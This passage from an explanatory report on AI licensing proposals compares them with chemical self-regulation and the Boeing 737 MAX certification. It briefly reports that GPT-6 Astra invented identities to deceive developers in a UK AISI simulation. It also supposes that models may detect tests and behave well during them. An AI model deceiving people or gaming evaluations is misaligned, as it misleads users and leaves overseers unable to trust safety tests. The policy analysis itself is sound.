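2. It submits a plan before it develops a model.
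3. It gets final approval before it deploys the model to the public.

Under the second and third steps, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes, the department could stop a project before training began. It could also order a developer to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

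The penalties are far harsher than those in the other bills. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could lose its authorisation and forfeit related assets. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be "playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

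Steinhauser has a point about the bill's wording. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive people. In UK AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, so the bill, read strictly, could ban a model that OpenAI already sells. The department would need to decide how much deception, and in what circumstances, makes a model illegal.

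The pause also has no end date. A president who disliked the law could leave the department half-staffed and keep the whole industry waiting, perhaps while offering to speed things up in return for favours from companies. Congress could reduce this danger by having the pause end on a set date unless it voted to extend it, but the pause might then end before any rules were ready.

An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal takes a slower route to licensing. Officials would first run a programme to evaluate advanced AI, then recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days of the bill becoming law. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a paper by MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, notes that the recommendation could include licensing. Congress would then know at least something about how well the tests worked before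 it made releases depend on them.

### A screening example

The numbers in this section are hypothetical. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for approval and 20 are dangerous. The tests catch 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the safe ones.

The agency catches 18 dangerous models and misses 2. It also delays 49 of the 980 safe models, or 5 per cent. Of the 67 models it holds back, only 18, or about 27 per cent, are dangerous. A developer whose model fails could therefore truthfully say that the model is probably safe, even though the tests are fairly accurate. This happens because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

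The screening is still useful because it reduces the share of released models that are dangerous from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent of the 933 that pass. Whether this is worth delaying 49 safe models depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do and how long the delays last. If a second test cleared most of the safe models within a week, the delays would do little harm.

The next table changes two assumptions. In the second row, the tests catch only half of the dangerous models, perhaps because some models detect tests and behave well during them. In the third, the agency reviews only the 100 models with the most worrying abilities, which include 19 of the 20 dangerous models. The figures are rounded.

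| Illustration | Models reviewed | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests catch 90%, all models reviewed | 1,000 | 18 | 2 | 49 |
| Tests catch 50%, all models reviewed | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 49 |
| Tests catch 90%, only 100 models reviewed | 100 | 17 | 3 | 4 |

Poor tests protect the public much less and wrongly hold just as many safe models. A narrow threshold lets about one more dangerous model through, but it cuts the number of safe models wrongly held from 49 to 4 and exempts 900 developers from applying.

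That result depends on the threshold selecting the dangerous models for review. If the agency chose the 100 models by computing power, and half of the 20 dangerous models were too small to be selected, it would miss 11 of them. A review threshold therefore needs a quick measure of what a model can do, such as a short test of its hacking or biology skills.

### The case for licensing

An op-ed on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that because some harms are impossible to repair, the government has to act beforehand, through licences, independent tests and the authority to halt dangerous work. It bases this argument on limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. This privilege is justifiable when a company's victims can get compensation, for instance from insurance after a chemical plant explodes, but no fund could compensate the victims of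 a catastrophe large enough to kill millions of people. The same reasoning applies to published model weights, which nobody can recall.

Developers also have most of the evidence. If officials have to prove that a system is dangerous, a company can protect itself by testing less or withholding doubtful results. A company that needs approval gains nothing by leaving officials uncertain, so it has a reason to run tests and explain the results. It could still run only the tests it expected to pass, so the agency would also need to run some of its own.

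Licensing could also help careful companies, because their rivals would have to wait too. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, and it can't cancel about 80 per cent of that, according to the op-ed. A company with such large bills will find it hard to stop selling its best product. If its licence allowed for a pause, it would have a reason to negotiate contracts that allowed one too.

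Formal approval might also protect a developer from officials suddenly changing their minds, as they did after the launch of Fable 5. A licence would have given Anthropic a written decision, and officials would have had to explain what had changed.

### The case against, and the replies

Delay is the most obvious drawback of requiring approval. While a model waits, doctors, programmers and security teams can't use it, and security flaws it would have found may go unfixed. An official also has more reason to fear approving a dangerous model than refusing a safe one, because a disaster draws more attention than the late arrival of a useful product.

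Fixed deadlines would help, but Congress would also have to decide what happens when an agency misses one. If a missed deadline counted as refusal, developers would gain little from having one. If it counted as approval, a dangerous model could go on sale because the agency was short of staff. A reasonable compromise would be to count a missed deadline as approval unless the agency had told a court beforehand what it had found and why it needed more time. The agency could still stop a dangerous model, and the developer would get a decision it could challenge.

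A more serious objection is that the tests are weak. An agency reviewing GPT-6 Astra would have had to choose between OpenAI's reassuring results and UK AISI's alarming ones. Government approval could also make customers less careful with a model that the tests had wrongly cleared. Supporters can reply that companies already make release decisions using the same imperfect tests, and have much more to gain from a favourable answer. That is a good reason to give the decision to an agency, but it doesn't make the agency's judgement reliable. Until the tests improve, approval should be conditional on the developer monitoring the model after release and reporting what the tests missed.

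Large companies might welcome rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6, which a start-up with 20 employees could hardly do. Setting the capability threshold so that it covers few models would solve much of this problem. Most start-ups build products on other companies' models or train weaker ones, so they would never need to apply. The government could also pay for the tests. But a small company that built a highly capable model would have to meet the same standard as OpenAI, because its model would be just as dangerous.

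The danger of political control is harder to answer. Officials in China can use approval to control what a model outputs about their government. A US administration might exert control less openly, for instance by delaying approval of Anthropic's next model until the company accepted the Pentagon's terms for using Claude. The op-ed supports licensing but warns that an administration must not use it to extract favours, "including unrestricted military access".

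Congress could publish the standards, limit them to a few named dangers and forbid officials from considering the political views in a model's output or the developer's other contracts. Judges could then overturn a refusal to approve a release if it had nothing to do with safety. These limits would address crude abuses, but a company losing millions of dollars a day may quietly accept an improper condition instead of suing. Officials would have less opportunity to apply such pressure if they had to decide within a short deadline and give reasons.

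Trump's most frequent objection is foreign competition. In September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A US licence would not stop a Chinese laboratory from building a dangerous model, and UK AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models are only months behind. Casar acknowledges that some in the industry oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements, and the op-ed argues that inspectors could verify an agreement because the best chips come from only a few factories.

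An agreement of that kind may take years, so the length of the American delay matters. The United States could lose its lead over China during an open-ended pause, but a 30-day review of a few models each year would use up only part of that lead. Whatever China did, the review would also keep the most capable American models from reaching criminals before anyone had checked the safeguards.

The case for licensing is strongest when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that passes a high capability threshold. Nobody can undo that release, so it makes sense for the developer to carry the burden of proof. The case is weaker for models that stay on the developer's own servers, because officials could still restrict them if they found a danger later. For these models, giving officials compulsory access for a few weeks and the power to halt the release would probably provide most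 of the same protection.

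## What chemical self-regulation and aircraft certification show

The AI arrangements of 2026 are too new to show whether promises, audits or approvals prevent accidents over many years. The chemical and aviation industries have longer records. American chemical companies have run a programme of self-regulation since 1989. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can refuse to certify an aircraft, which is the kind of power licensing would create over AI.

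### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. Every member had to take part.

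The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. One code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company decide how large the reduction should be. Companies assessed their own progress every year. A board member described enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

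Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Some thought embarrassment in front of other executives, shared values and the exchange of good ideas would be enough. Others expected companies to join to improve their reputation and then do little. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested these predictions on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. Only 160 firms were members by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

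US law requires factories above a certain size to report their toxic emissions. Adding up the pounds would be misleading because some chemicals are much more poisonous than others, so the researchers weighted each chemical by its danger. A pound of arsenic counted as 1 and a pound of isopropyl alcohol as 1/5,000. They then estimated what a facility of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit that year, and scored each facility on the difference:

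relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − predicted weighted emissions

A firm improved if its average score fell from one year to the next.

Firms that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. That result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between firms, so the evidence that membership slowed progress is fairly weak. But none of their tests showed members improving faster, which was the programme's aim.

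The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully claim to be part of a large improvement. But non-members began cutting emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked worse partly because they reported emissions more carefully.

They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear plants police one another. The institute has twice given the government's nuclear regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Peer pressure seems to have worked better there, though the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition.

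### What outside certification added

By 2002, Responsible Care had added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, it required every member to get outside certification.

In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado compared members' plants with others, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant average effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest benefit.

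One likely reason is that certifiers mainly check how a company manages safety, and a plant can have an orderly management system without cutting its emissions. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits. Members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45 per cent since 2017. Their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 per cent, while the number of facilities reporting those pollutants has grown by 14 per cent. The figures don't compare members with non-members, so they can't show how much the programme contributed.

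King later argued that successful programmes need both impartial checks and outside pressure, either from campaign groups or from the threat of regulation (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*). Certification provided the checks but did not by itself provide the pressure.

### How Boeing helped certify its own aircraft

Airlines cannot fly passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA certifies it. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it delegates much of the work to manufacturers. At Boeing, selected employees examine designs on the FAA's behalf while remaining on Boeing's payroll. According to World of Aviation, the FAA office that supervised them had only 47 employees.

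Delegation makes sense because an aircraft's designers know it best, and the FAA's safety record had long been excellent. But the agency relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, according to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021).

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose pointing too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used the reading from only one.

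Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training, and the discounts could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might mean "a greater certification and training impact".

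The table draws on *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

| When | What people at Boeing knew | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic"; federal guidance assumes 4 seconds | The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the agency |
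| March 2016 | Boeing had given MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed | The officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual that day did not know about the change |
| June 2016 | An employee working on the FAA's behalf worried about faulty sensor readings | The employee did not pass this on |
| August 2017 | An alert that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft | Boeing did not tell the agency until after the first crash |

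The FAA originally planned to review MCAS itself but handed the final approval back to Boeing late in the process, according to Insurance Journal (2020). FAA engineers examined the software in detail only after the first crash, and some of them had not fully understood how it worked until then.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. It could have refused, but it did not know the facts that would have given it a reason to. Government auditors concluded that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process (Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*). Enforcing the existing rules more strictly might therefore not have prevented the crashes, because those rules did not require Boeing to share some of what it knew, including the test pilot's result.

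### Two crashes, a grounding and a return to service

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots lost control and all 189 people on board died. The FAA warned other pilots about the problem but deleted a reference to MCAS from its draft warning.

In December the agency estimated that, without a fix, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software, which was due in April 2019. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another sensor failed, killing all 157 people on board.

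The best defence of the FAA is that a fix was only months away. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of one during a four-month wait would be about 15 per cent. Airlines were flying only a small part of the eventual fleet, so officials could reasonably have put the chance well below that. But they were applying an average to a danger they had only just begun to understand, and one nearly new aircraft had already crashed.

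The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the EU and Canada had already acted. The two crashes had killed 346 people, and the grounding lasted 20 months (Aviacionaldia, *New report cites weaknesses in FAA certification of 737 MAX*, 2021). The FAA's account of the review that followed (2022) lists three flaws in the MCAS flight-control software: it relied on a single sensor, it could activate repeatedly, and it had too much power over the tail. The redesigned software compares both sensors and activates only once per event.

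Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, drawing on whistleblowers' accounts, reported that even during this review Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The long halt gave the FAA time to learn about the software but did not end the agency's dependence on Boeing.

### Whether oversight improved

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and how it might fail. The FAA must individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. The law also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety violations.

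These provisions address what went wrong on the 737 MAX, but the evidence since then is mixed. The FAA accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations, but two were still open in June 2026. One concerned the rule for adding new technology to old designs. That rule was central to the MAX, a version of an aircraft first certified in 1967.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put its bolts back. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in June 2025 that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed to the accident. The FAA had failed to properly supervise the factory rather than the design, so the accident doesn't prove that the 2020 reforms failed. The FAA has since tried delegating more gradually. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors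 issuing them in alternate weeks.

The FAA's use of smaller penalties is also open to criticism. Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the broken sensor alert after discovering the fault, even though the alert was part of the approved design. Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, who led the House investigation, later asked the auditors to examine why the FAA had not acted against the company (DeFazio and Larsen). A fine would have been the kind of mild sanction that responsive regulation relies on.

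### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Aviation has a better record of getting people to admit mistakes. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misread their instructions and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

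The FAA responded by setting up a national reporting system. It soon handed the system to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller sends NASA a report, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If the FAA finds out about a violation some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who filed a report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

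People have filed more than two million reports, which suggests that many professionals trust the system, though it doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, by contrast, 29 per cent of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting "undue pressure".

The protection is also narrow. It spares the person who made the mistake but doesn't stop the FAA from grounding an aircraft if the report reveals a fault.

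### What carries over to AI

Like Responsible Care, the White House Accord prescribes procedures without setting a level of safety. The chemical studies give little reason to expect that auditors paid by the companies will make up for this on their own. The accord's six signatories can watch one another more easily than 160 could, but they also compete much harder than nuclear power plants did.

The 737 MAX shows how licensing can fail. A government with the power to refuse a release could still approve a dangerous model because it didn't know what to ask. Any approval law should therefore require developers to disclose specific facts, including results that alarmed their own testers and any change they make after the government's tests. Continuing to train a model while officials examine an earlier version would be much like Boeing's 2016 change to MCAS.

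An AI regulator would also have a harder job than the FAA because there are no agreed safety tests for AI. The FAA had a standard for how quickly a pilot should react, and Boeing's own result did not meet it. The test results for GPT-6 Astra conflicted, so even a regulator with full access to the evidence might still not have known whether to approve the model. The lack of agreed tests also makes self-regulation harder to judge. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required members and non-members to report the same chemicals in the same units. Compulsory incident reports in a common format would give researchers similar data for AI, though incidents are a less precise measure than pounds of chemicals.

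Aviation's timetable would not work for AI. Boeing announced the 737 MAX in 2011 and got it certified in 2017, whereas AI developers can replace their best models within months. A review lasting years would mostly examine models that had already been replaced. But a developer can change a model on its own servers within days, so most halts could be far shorter than the 737 MAX's 20-month grounding.

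Aviation has also become safer partly by learning from accidents, which works because authorities can ground every aircraft of the same type while they investigate. They could not withdraw every copy of a model whose weights are public, but a report on its faults could still help people defend against it and improve the next model.

Protected reporting would probably work better for AI companies' employees than for the companies. An engineer, like a pilot, mainly fears punishment, and the law can remove much of that fear. A company may fear losing its product more than paying a fine, and no government should promise to leave a dangerous model on sale because its developer was honest. A government could promise not to fine a developer for an incident reported promptly, and to restrict the model only as far as the danger required. Removing names would also protect companies less than it protects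 pilots, since so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which one filed a report. Because a detailed account of a jailbreak could help attackers, the recipient would have to keep some reports secret until the developer had fixed the flaw.
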